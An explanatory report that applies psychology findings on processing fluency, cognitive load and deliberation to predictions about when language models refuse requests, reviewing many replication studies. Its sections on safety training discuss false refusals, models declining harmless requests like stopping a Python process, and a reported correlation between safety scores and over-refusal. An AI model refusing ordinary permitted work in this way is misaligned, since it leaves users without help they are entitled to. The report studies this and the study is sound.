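# What processing-fluency research in psychology predicts about safety judgments in language models

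## What are processing fluency, cognitive load and refusal?

Processing fluency is the felt ease of perceiving, understanding or recalling something. Systematic research on it began in the psychology of memory in the 1980s. Psychologists have since claimed that ease makes statements seem truer and acts seem less wrong, and that difficulty makes people think harder. A related line of work claims that keeping a person's mind busy changes their moral judgments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help with some requests and refuse others. If the claims about people also held for models, the wording or setting of a request could change whether a model helps, even when the user wants the same thing.

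Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether the colour of a sentence affects whether people judge it true, even though the colour is irrelevant to its truth. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 sentences, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white computer screen and asked whether each was true. Some sentences appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are fainter.

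Researchers can do something loosely similar to a model. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a harmless request about how to open an office filing cabinet and fetch documents from it legally and securely. They rewrote it in steps until it asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. They did the same with other requests and counted how often models refused the versions at each step. Unlike changing a sentence's colour, this rewriting changes the words and can remove details, such as the filing cabinet.

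### Fluency and the misreading of ease

Disfluency is felt difficulty in processing, for example from a hard-to-read font. Ease and difficulty can both have several sources. Perceptual fluency is how easily someone can make out what they see or hear, which depends on things like contrast, typeface or a speaker's accent. Conceptual fluency is how easily they can work out what it means, and it is higher for a simple message that fits its context than for a convoluted one. Retrieval fluency is how easily they can bring something to mind. In the classic illustration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words start with "r" or have it as their third letter. Words that start with "r" are easier to think of, so they seem more common, although they are rarer.

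Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, connect perceptual fluency with whether people like or believe something, and retrieval fluency with how closely an attitude follows the arguments a person has just recalled. But the different kinds of fluency feel much the same, according to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, and people can't easily tell from the feeling what caused it. The standard explanation of fluency effects starts from this ambiguity. According to Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, a person must experience the ease or difficulty, attribute it to the thing being judged, and then interpret it.

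The experience of ease comes first because people don't notice most of their processing. They do not notice how easily they recognise their own family at breakfast, but they would immediately notice a stranger at the table. On this account, ease has little influence unless it differs from a baseline, an expectation or the previous item. A list of sentences printed entirely in pale yellow should therefore affect a reader's beliefs less than a list that mixes pale yellow with dark blue.

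People can misjudge why a task feels difficult, because they are much better at noticing the feeling than at identifying its cause. Someone who struggles to think of words with "r" as the third letter might blame a headache, and would then not take the struggle as evidence that such words are rare in English. In Schwarz's example, people read instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font. They attribute the difficulty of reading to the exercise and expect it to be demanding. Readers who notice that the font is the problem should stop making that inference.

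Even when people trace a feeling of ease to its correct source, they still have to interpret it, since ease has no fixed meaning. A name may be easy to read because it is famous, because it is common or because the reader saw it yesterday, and people usually choose the explanation that fits the question they are answering. In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) describe how a person who struggles to recall twelve childhood events may conclude either that nothing bad happened or that something bad must have, depending on what they believe about how memory works. Unkelbach and Greifeneder argue that people can also learn from feedback what ease means in a given setting, and the learned meaning may be the reverse of the usual one.

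Relying on ease to judge truth can be reasonable. Unkelbach and Greifeneder compare it to judging distance by how dense a surface's texture looks, which is an imperfect but useful cue. Statements that fit known facts, or that a person has heard from several sources, are easier to process and also more likely to be true. The cue misleads when the ease comes from something irrelevant, like the colour of the letters.

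### Cognitive load, dual-process theory and two dilemmas

Cognitive load is demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Experimenters often impose it with a second task. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, had participants read the background of a moral dilemma, showed them a pattern of dots for two or three seconds, and then asked for a decision. Afterwards, participants had to pick the pattern they had seen from four options. The high-load pattern was five dots scattered over a four-by-four grid, while the low-load pattern was four dots in a single row or column, which takes very little effort to remember.

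The motivation is dual-process theory, which holds that judgment comes from a fast intuitive process and a slow deliberate one. *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions* summarises the version by the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, in which deliberate processing by definition needs working memory and intuitive processing does not. The two processes typically differ in speed, but that isn't part of the definition. *Emotion Beyond Bias* points out that careful versions of the theory no longer equate "intuitive" with emotional or mistaken. Theorists still disagree about how the two processes interact. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* contrasts a model in which intuition supplies a default answer that deliberation may override with one in which both run at once and compete. In both models, a task that fills working memory should hamper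 deliberation and leave intuition largely unaffected.

The psychologist Joshua Greene applied this to morality with a pair of imaginary cases. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him and saves the five. Both choices trade one life for five, but people judge them differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 volunteers, collected on a website. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 51% in the footbridge dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the man's death is the means of saving the five and the bystander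 must use personal force, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting the trolley.

Experimenters call sacrificing one person the utilitarian response, because it gives the best total outcome, and leaving that person alone the deontological response, because it follows a rule against harming. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes Greene's model, in which deontological judgments come mainly from intuitive emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from controlled reasoning.

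The labels describe people's answers, and inferring how people reasoned from those answers requires further assumptions. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, list them: people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake along the way. If a group splits evenly between pulling the lever and leaving it, half of its members may be reasoning as utilitarians, or they may all be guessing.

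### How a language model comes to refuse

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to do what a request asks. In this report, the reason is possible harm unless stated otherwise. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pretrained model will continue a bomb manual about as readily as a recipe, and safety training then teaches it to refuse. In the simplest form of safety training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse similar requests.

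Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, did this on a small scale. They took four models that had not yet had training in following instructions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B among them, and trained them on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 safety examples. The ordinary instructions are there for a reason, since a model that trained on nothing but refusals could end up refusing nearly everything. Xue and colleagues write the balance as a formula, in which L is the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

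L = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with helpful answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Raising it makes the model more resistant to harmful requests and may make it less reliable on ordinary ones. Large developers also use more elaborate methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's preferences between answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles replaces much of that feedback. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes exaggerated refusal as a possible side effect of stronger safety training.

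A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. One of Kim and Kim's trained models declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, as well as how to blow up a house. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A single word can trigger a false refusal, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) investigates which words do this.

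Xue and colleagues trace false refusals to the training pairs. For example, a training request might ask for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine users. Training links the refusal to the deception, but also to "create a video" and "can you help me", because those phrases preceded the same refusal. Kim and Kim express this idea by treating a request x as the sum of two signals, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem is what the person wants and φ_surf is the surface pattern of the words. In this framing, a false refusal occurs when the surface pattern outweighs the intent. They offer the equation as a way of thinking about the problem and do not assume that a model's internals divide so neatly.

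*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites earlier work that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and false refusal rates across 32 leading models. A high count of refused harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, because a model can reach it by refusing more of everything. *Blind Refusal* also argues that the usual definition of a false refusal, declining a harmless request, is too narrow. A request for help getting around an unjust rule is not harmless in the ordinary sense, because it involves breaking a rule, but declining it may still be a mistake. The narrow definition is enough for comparing two wordings of the same request.

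A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. An ordinary model has largely committed to refusing once it opens its reply with "I'm sorry", whereas a reasoning model can first write several paragraphs about what the user might want and whether helping would be dangerous, which then influence its answer. Researchers can often lengthen or shorten this reasoning, so its length is the closest equivalent in a model to the time a person has to think.

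### Four predictions

The ease prediction is that people judge material truer, safer or less wrong when it is easier to process. For a model, it would mean fewer refusals when a request is worded in an expected way and more when the same request is worded oddly. This makes sense even if the model feels nothing. Winkielman and colleagues allow for unfelt fluency, in which processing effort influences a judgment without producing a feeling, and some of the computer simulations they describe treat fluency as how closely a stimulus matches learned patterns. Safety training complicates the prediction because it makes certain wordings familiar as things to refuse. A plainly worded harmful request may closely match the training examples, and that familiarity would make refusal more likely.

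According to the effort prediction, material that is harder to process triggers more careful thought. Odd wording should then lead a model to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, perhaps after longer reasoning. A model that writes no reasoning does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it produces, so it is hard to see where the extra care would come from. Harmless requests in odd wording can be used to test the effort prediction against the ease prediction, since the model should refuse them less often if the effort prediction is right and more often if the ease prediction is. Harmful requests in odd wording can't be used this way, because both predictions imply a refusal.

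Cognitive load, such as a second task, should weaken deliberate judgment but not intuitive judgment. Greene's model therefore predicts fewer utilitarian responses from people who must also remember a pattern of dots. For a language model, the load could be a second task in the prompt or a great deal of surrounding material. This should weaken refusals if refusing takes deliberation. If refusing is closer to an intuitive rule against harm, refusals should persist, and the model should wrongly refuse more harmless requests that look bad at first glance. Psychology does not settle which of these a model's refusals resemble. It is also uncertain whether a long prompt strains a model in any way comparable to a full working memory.

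The deliberation prediction is that more time or reasoning changes the verdict in a predictable direction. For people facing the trolley cases, Greene's model predicts a shift towards the utilitarian response. To test a language model, researchers would vary how much it reasons before answering and compare its refusals. If deliberation corrects mistakes, the language model should refuse fewer harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones. Applying Greene's model literally would instead predict more weighing of outcomes and so more compliance, including with some harmful requests. Unless researchers pick a direction in advance, almost any change would seem to fit the deliberation prediction.

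A prediction about models requires a reliable effect in people and a good reason to expect the same effect in models. Other researchers failed to replicate several of the human findings, and where the human effect is doubtful, a matching pattern in a model needs a separate explanation. The inference from people to models can fail even when the human effect is solid. For example, the reworded request may also be vaguer, or the safety training examples alone may explain the refusals, with no effect of processing ease.

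## Do people judge easily processed things to be truer and safer?

Psychologists knew by the late 1970s that people find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. That could be sensible, since they may remember hearing it from someone they trust. Reber and Schwarz found that the colour of a sentence also affected whether people believed it, though colour gives them no such reason. Participants read statements about which country a city is in, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They judged statements in fainter colours true about as often as chance would predict, and those in clearer colours more often.

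The effect was small, with a d of 0.13. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.13 means a randomly chosen clear statement would be rated higher than a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### Repetition

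Repetition has a larger effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

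*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of 51 studies on whether repetition makes statements seem truer. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Their ratings of the same statement rose by less between the first encounter and the second (d = 0.39).

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They had reason to suspect that some results were missing. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant one, and their own analysis showed that small studies with weak results were under-represented. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) on a scale almost identical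 to d. Most of the studies raised some concern about bias, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the 43 studies rated at low risk of bias did not give significantly different results.

The effect is about as large for false statements as for true ones, and knowing the relevant facts doesn't protect people from it. Paraphrases seem to work as well as exact repeats, although only 16 of the 366 estimates came from paraphrases. The effect depends much more on what people do when they first encounter a statement. It averaged 0.42 when they did an irrelevant task and only 0.10 when they judged whether the statement was true. When the first encounter came with a sign that the statement was false, such as an unreliable source, the effect reversed, and people later found the statement less believable than a new one. General warnings that some statements might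 be false made no clear difference. The effect was also weaker for news headlines, at 0.17, and other researchers have found that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable.

### Does a change in ease matter more than its level?

According to the discrepancy account, ease or difficulty of processing affects judgments mainly when it is surprising. The psychologists Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams found an example in 1998, when they asked people to read words and non-words aloud and say which ones they had already seen in the experiment. Some non-words, such as "phrawg", looked difficult but sounded like real words. People were more likely to mistakenly "recognise" these non-words than ordinary words, even though they processed the ordinary words more easily.

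In 2008 Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke applied the idea to judgments of truth. Their participants read several statements shown at one level of contrast, then a statement shown at the same level or a different one. Clear statements seemed truer than faint ones only when the contrast had just changed. Other psychologists have used the same design to study ratings of moral wrongness.

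The account could also explain why Dechêne and colleagues got two different figures for the effect of repetition. If new statements feel harder to process next to repeated ones, they should lose some credibility, which would make the gap between the two larger than the repeated statements' gain. The account also implies that repetition should have little effect when every statement on the list is a repeat. Ye and colleagues could not settle this, because only five of their estimates came from experiments in which one group judged repeated statements and another judged new ones.

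Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, failed to replicate the 2008 result in two online experiments. Neither the level of contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected how true the statements seemed. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation was strong enough to affect reading. They pooled their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than psychologists had thought. The discrepancy account might still be right about other kinds of ease, but its main evidence from contrast is now in doubt for truth judgments.

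### Does the source of the ease matter?

Contrast may also be a poor cue for this judgment. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, proposed that people rely on ease of understanding when they judge content and on ease of seeing when they judge appearance. They tested this by varying both repetition and contrast. Participants first read 28 trivia statements. They then saw paraphrases of these mixed with new statements, half in high contrast and half in low, and rated how true or how pretty each one was on a six-point scale.

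In the first experiment, each of the 264 participants made only one kind of judgment, so those rating beauty could have stopped reading the words. The second experiment, with 102 participants, prevented this by showing each statement for five seconds and telling participants which judgment to make only after it disappeared. The table gives the difference in average rating, in points on the six-point scale.

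| Judgment | Repeated minus new content | High minus low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Beauty, first experiment | no reliable difference | 1.00 |
| Beauty, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Contrast affected truth judgments here, unlike in Aktepe and Heck's experiments, but only about a quarter as much as repetition did. For beauty judgments, contrast had the larger effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the view Schwarz has defended, that all kinds of fluency feel much the same and so should have the same effects.

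Some evidence supports Schwarz. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on statements in which clear print signalled falsehood and faint print signalled truth. Afterwards they judged repeated statements to be *less* true than new ones. The training had varied only contrast, so participants seem to have treated ease from contrast and ease from repetition as the same thing. But when Rita Silva and colleagues ran similar training in 2016 and then varied contrast and repetition together, participants applied the reversed rule to contrast but still judged repeated statements to be truer. Vogel and colleagues infer that people can tell the two cues apart when both are present and favour the one that seems more relevant. When only one cue is available, they may use it even if it is a poor one.

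It's less clear that repetition makes statements seem true by making them easier to process. According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, a statement seems true when the concepts in it are coherently linked in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. In a 2017 experiment by Unkelbach and Sarah Rom, seeing the statement that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera made people faster to process the contradictory statement that *Falstaff* was his last, but they found this second statement less believable.

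Vogel and colleagues reply that the relevant kind of ease is how smoothly a statement's meaning fits what a person already knows, which response times mostly fail to measure. They may be right, but this makes the fluency explanation so similar to the referential theory that it is hard to think of an experiment that would distinguish them.

### Hard names and risk

The finding closest to a safety judgment is that students rated invented food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked 20 students to imagine reading food labels and to rate ten additives from 1 (very safe) to 7 (very harmful). Five had fairly easy names, such as Magnalroxate, and five had hard ones, such as Hnegripitrom, all twelve letters long. The additives with hard names averaged 4.12, and those with easy names averaged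 3.70.

In a second study, 15 students rated additives with hard names as both newer and more harmful than those with easy names, with average harm ratings of 4.76 and 3.68. Differences in perceived novelty statistically accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm. Song and Schwarz concluded that a hard name makes a substance seem unfamiliar, and that people see unfamiliar things as risky.

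Song and Schwarz tested an alternative explanation, that easy names are just pleasant and people rate pleasant things more favourably. They used amusement-park rides because risk is part of their appeal. They asked some of 35 students to look for exciting rides, and others to imagine feeling unwell and look for rides to avoid. Rides with hard names like Vaiveahtoishi seemed both more adventurous and riskier than rides with easy names like Chunta. If pleasantness were the explanation, the hard names should have made the rides seem duller.

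These samples are tiny, but the small number of names is a worse problem. With enough participants, an experiment on ten names can show that people rate those ten names differently, but not that hard names in general seem riskier, because the five hard ones may share some other feature that makes them seem riskier. A test of language models that relied on a handful of reworded requests would have the same weakness.

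Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, dealt with this by making many new names. In one of their studies, described in full in Bahník's doctoral thesis, 572 online participants each rated ten names drawn at random from a pool of Song and Schwarz's ten and fifty new ones. The researchers made the new names by randomly changing two letters in the names of real medicines. For the original names, harm ratings fell by 0.48 points with each one-point increase in ease of pronunciation on a five-point scale. For the new names, they fell by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.39 to a rise of 0.16.

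A laboratory study with 186 Czech participants showed the same pattern, with a drop of 0.15 for the original names and 0.03 for new ones. The difference between original and new names was significant only when Bahník and Vranka combined the two studies.

Some of the Czech participants also rated how novel the additives seemed. In both sets, additives with harder-to-pronounce names seemed newer. But in the set of new names, the additives that seemed newer did not seem more harmful, which undercuts Song and Schwarz's explanation of their result.

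Bahník and Vranka then tested ride names, using 950 participants and 206 names of six to thirteen letters. Participants judged rides with harder names to be riskier and more adventurous, but those names were also usually longer, as were all three hard names in the original study. Once Bahník and Vranka controlled for length, pronunciation made no difference. The effect of length could still be a fluency effect, since long names may be harder to process. But this can't explain the additives result, because those names were all equally long.

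Other researchers had reported three successful replications, but according to Bahník, two used the same names as Song and Schwarz and the third used only four names. Pronunciation may affect other judgments more. *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* (Newman, Sanson and colleagues, 2014) found that people were more likely to believe a claim when it came from someone with an easily pronounced name. In another experiment in Bahník's thesis, people liked made-up words better when they were easier to pronounce. However, they did not read those words any faster, which raises some doubt about whether pronunciation is a good measure of how easily a word is processed.

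### When difficulty counts in a thing's favour

Several other findings contradict a simple preference for ease. Winkielman and colleagues explain them partly by what people believe difficulty means. Shoppers sometimes value a product less when its advertisement is easy to read, presumably because they take ease to mean the product is common. People's goals matter too. Someone who enjoys ambiguous films may be disappointed by one that is easy to follow, and a voter may dislike an opponent's message more because it is clear.

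How easy something is to process can depend on the task. People like androgynous faces when they only have to detect that a face is present, which is easy because such faces are close to the average human face. They dislike the same faces when they have to sort them into male and female, which is harder.

This account can explain almost any result after the fact by appealing to beliefs, goals or tasks, so predictions made in advance are more informative. Bahník and Vranka predicted that hard-to-pronounce names would seem safer in categories where the dangerous examples are the famous ones, such as criminals in the news. People they surveyed also thought that a serial killer with a familiar name would be more dangerous and a tourist destination with a familiar name less dangerous.

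An early study seemed to show the reversal for criminals, but the result went the other way when Bahník and Vranka replaced two of the names. They also tested the same names in two settings where they expected opposite results, and the setting made no difference. Unkelbach reversed the usual effect on truth judgments, but only after training people on examples. A general belief about what familiar names mean does not seem to be enough to reverse the effect.

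Repetition is the only one of these effects secure enough to support a prediction about language models, and researchers can repeat a claim to a model as easily as to a person. However, repetition makes claims seem truer, which is different from making requests seem safer. The effect of colour contrast on perceived truth is small and may not be real, and a model that receives only text gets the same characters whatever their colour. The evidence that ease of processing affects people's safety judgments comes largely from judgments about ten invented food additives.

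## Does difficult text make people think more carefully?

In 2007 the psychologist Adam Alter and three colleagues reported that students reasoned better when print was hard to read. They gave 40 Princeton undergraduates the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Half the students got the problems in clear black print and half in smaller, pale grey italics. Students with the faint print solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for those with the clear print. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath* both cite the result.

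In the best-known of the three problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 0.05, or 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to suspect that the first answer needs checking.

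That makes the test a good way to check the effort prediction, that difficulty prompts more careful thought. Alter and colleagues proposed that readers find faint print difficult and mistake this for difficulty in the problem itself. In their account, readers then trust their first answer less, think it over, and sometimes find the error. Most later studies checked only whether people gave more correct answers, but some also measured confidence, thinking time or changes of mind.

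### The replications

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, 13 of them new, for a total of 7,367 participants. The table shows how many people solved each problem in the original experiment and in all 17 studies together.

| Problem | Clear print, 2007 | Faint print, 2007 | Clear print, all studies | Hard-to-read print, all studies |
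|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Machines | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Lily pads | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average score out of 3 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from difficult text. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. With so many participants, the researchers would almost certainly have detected an effect a quarter as large as the original.

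The 2007 gain came entirely from the second problem: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. Only 4 of the 20 students with clear print solved it. Meyer and colleagues think this group did badly by chance, because half of another 300 Princeton students had solved the same problem. If the clear-print group had done as well, the original result would not have been significant (p = 0.36). Faint print never helped with the bat-and-ball problem, even in 2007, though people often use that problem to illustrate the effect.

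Alter and colleagues had also reported a benefit for syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion is meant to follow from two premises. In "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers," the conclusion doesn't follow, but the argument is tempting because the conclusion is true. The researchers gave 41 people six syllogisms and analyzed two of medium difficulty. Participants with the hard-to-read font got 64% of these right, compared with 42% for the easy font.

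*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated 28 published findings, found no benefit from a hard-to-read font when people solved syllogisms. The main comparison used the 2,580 people who took the test in English in a laboratory, because people online could zoom in on the text. Those with the hard font solved 1.10 syllogisms on average, and those with the easy font solved 1.13 (d = −0.03). The result was the same in the full sample of 6,935.

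### Were the problems too hard?

Alter and colleagues reasonably replied to an early failed replication that extra thought can help only people who are able to solve the problem. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), who had reported the failure, partly agree. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, they accept that hard fonts may improve accuracy among people of high cognitive ability, the only participants for whom they had found a benefit, but deny that the problems were too hard for the other participants.

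The larger data set doesn't support the exception for able people. Yale students did no better with hard fonts, and neither did people with high scores on a test of general intelligence. In a more direct test, Meyer and colleagues told participants, after they had answered, that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. Before the hint, these people averaged 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one.

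Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether weak number skills could be hiding an effect. They gave 310 people the usual numerical problems and also verbal trick questions that need no maths. The hard-to-read font helped with neither, regardless of how good participants were with numbers. In a second experiment with 311 people, an instruction to pay attention and reflect substantially improved answers to the verbal questions. So participants could do better by thinking harder, but the font didn't make them do so. When Sirota and colleagues updated the pooled analysis of maths problems, the data were about 150 times more likely if hard-to-read fonts have no effect than if they help.

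### More time, same answers

Hard-to-read fonts slow people down a little. In the four studies that timed the Cognitive Reflection Test, people typically took 53 seconds with a hard-to-read font and 50 with a normal one. The extra three seconds don't necessarily mean that people thought more carefully.

Difficult text may make people think for longer. Thompson and colleagues had participants give a quick first answer, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider. The font didn't affect how fast people gave their first answer, but those with the hard font spent longer reconsidering. In other experiments, the delay remained after the researchers had allowed for reading time. Even so, participants were no more likely to change their answers.

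Hard-to-read fonts didn't make people less sure of their answers either, which is a problem for the idea that difficult text prompts careful thinking by lowering confidence. Alter and colleagues had reported that disfluency lowers confidence, but they measured this in people who were doing a different kind of task or had been told not to solve the problems. Thompson and colleagues asked people who were actually reasoning, and confidence was about the same in both fonts. One of the studies in the pooled analysis also measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and found that the font had no effect on their size.

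Reading more slowly improves an answer only if the reader uses the extra time in a way that can correct a mistake. A reader might instead spend it making out the letters or thinking about the font. Thompson and colleagues suggest that most people spend it finding reasons for the answer they already have. To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to check whether 10 cents fits both conditions. Even noticing a mistake may not be enough. According to Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, dual-process theories explain a good deal about how people detect errors and much less about how they decide to correct them. Because extra time doesn't guarantee better thinking, there is also reason not to treat the length of a model's written reasoning as a measure of its care.

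Studies of learning show a similar gap. A 2011 experiment suggested that students remember more from hard-to-read material, and in 2015 Meyer and colleagues thought the evidence on memory was fairly good. Xie, Zhou and Liu then pooled 25 articles on learning from texts, with 3,135 participants, in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (2018). Disfluency increased study time (d = 0.52) and made people expect to remember less (d = −0.43). It had no effect on what they recalled (d = −0.01) or on their ability to apply it to new questions (d = 0.03). Other psychologists later found coding errors in the recall data but could largely reproduce the result for applying knowledge, so the recall result is less secure.

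People in these studies noticed the difficulty, lowered their expectations and took longer, much as the theory predicts, but they didn't learn more. A rival account, cognitive load theory, holds that poor legibility uses up working memory and should make learning worse, but Xie and colleagues found no overall sign of that either. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015) point out in *Fortune is fickle* that the hard fonts in the 2011 experiment were also unusual, so where such fonts did help, they may simply have attracted attention.

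The original claim still shapes practical advice. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends a harder-to-read font in an AI transcription tool so that users will catch more errors. In the closest test of that advice, described by Cui and Liu (2022) in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, people proofread text in Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed with gaps in its letters to make it more memorable. They missed more typing errors than usual and were no better at spotting mistakes in grammar or word choice.

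### Moses and the Ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It's relevant to safety judgments because the task is to notice that something is wrong with a question before answering it.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, reported that a hard-to-read font helps people notice misleading questions. They warned students that some questions might have no correct answer, then showed them the Moses question in an easy or a hard font. With the easy font, 15 of 17 students gave the mistaken answer "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the hard font. But the hard font also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The hard font seems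 to have made participants doubt whatever came to mind first, even when it was right, but it didn't obviously make them analyze the questions more carefully.

Meyer and Frederick asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston the Moses question. Font made almost no difference, with 69% answering "two" in the normal font and 66% in the hard one. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they gave no warning about trick questions. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, kept the warning and found an effect in 51 people online. In the easy font, 23 of 25 answered "two", compared with 18 of 26 in the hard one (p = 0.04). If one more person in the hard-font group had answered "two", the difference would not have been significant.

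The warning could explain the positive results, since readers who expect trick questions know what to check for. The results could also be due to chance, since they come from fewer than a hundred people and a single trick question. A large study that varied both the warning and the font, and used many different questions, could distinguish between these explanations.

Another result supporting the effort prediction comes from a much larger sample. People tend to choose a safe option over a gamble when a problem describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, tested this effect with easy and hard fonts in a preregistered study of 732 people. With the easy font, 68% chose the safe option when the problem described lives saved and 36% when it described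 deaths. The hard font narrowed the gap, to 62% and 42%.

The gap shrank from 32 points to 20, as it should if people read the hard font more carefully, but it could also shrink if some people gave up and picked at random. Random picking would move both figures towards 50%, and both did move that way. Korn and colleagues' own Bayesian comparison favoured, by about six to one, a model in which the font did not change the framing effect. In their previous experiment, with 271 people, they had told participants to expect difficult print, and the framing effect was larger in the hard font on all four questions, though not reliably so. The same group found no benefit from the hard font on seven logic questions.

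### When difficulty encourages shortcuts

All the problems so far, except the framing one, have a correct response, but many judgments don't, including the moral dilemmas that some psychologists have printed in faint fonts. Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, studied shopping decisions, where people can settle for a good enough option. In six preregistered experiments with about 4,800 participants in total, hard-to-read information made people rely *more* on shortcuts.

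In each experiment, one product had better features and the other had only a better-known brand, a preferred country of origin or a recommendation. In the first experiment, 24.2% of people chose the weaker blender when the descriptions were easy to read, compared with 35.1% when they were hard to read. More people also put off choosing when the descriptions were hard to read. The effect held when participants could win the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

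Some people in the hard-font group likely skipped the text, and may have gone by the brand instead. Only 210 of them could recall every feature of both blenders, compared with 250 in the easy-font group. But Mohsenin and Munz found the same pattern among people who could recall every feature, which suggests that skipping doesn't fully explain the result.

Another experiment supports the idea that people mistake the source of the difficulty. Some participants got a warning that the font would make the text harder to read. With the easy font, 18.0% of people chose the recommended product, compared with 34.5% with the hard font and 24.5% with the hard font plus the warning. People who knew the font caused the difficulty seem to have been less inclined to treat the choice itself as difficult. Treating the choice as difficult is the first step of Alter's chain, but here it led to less analysis.

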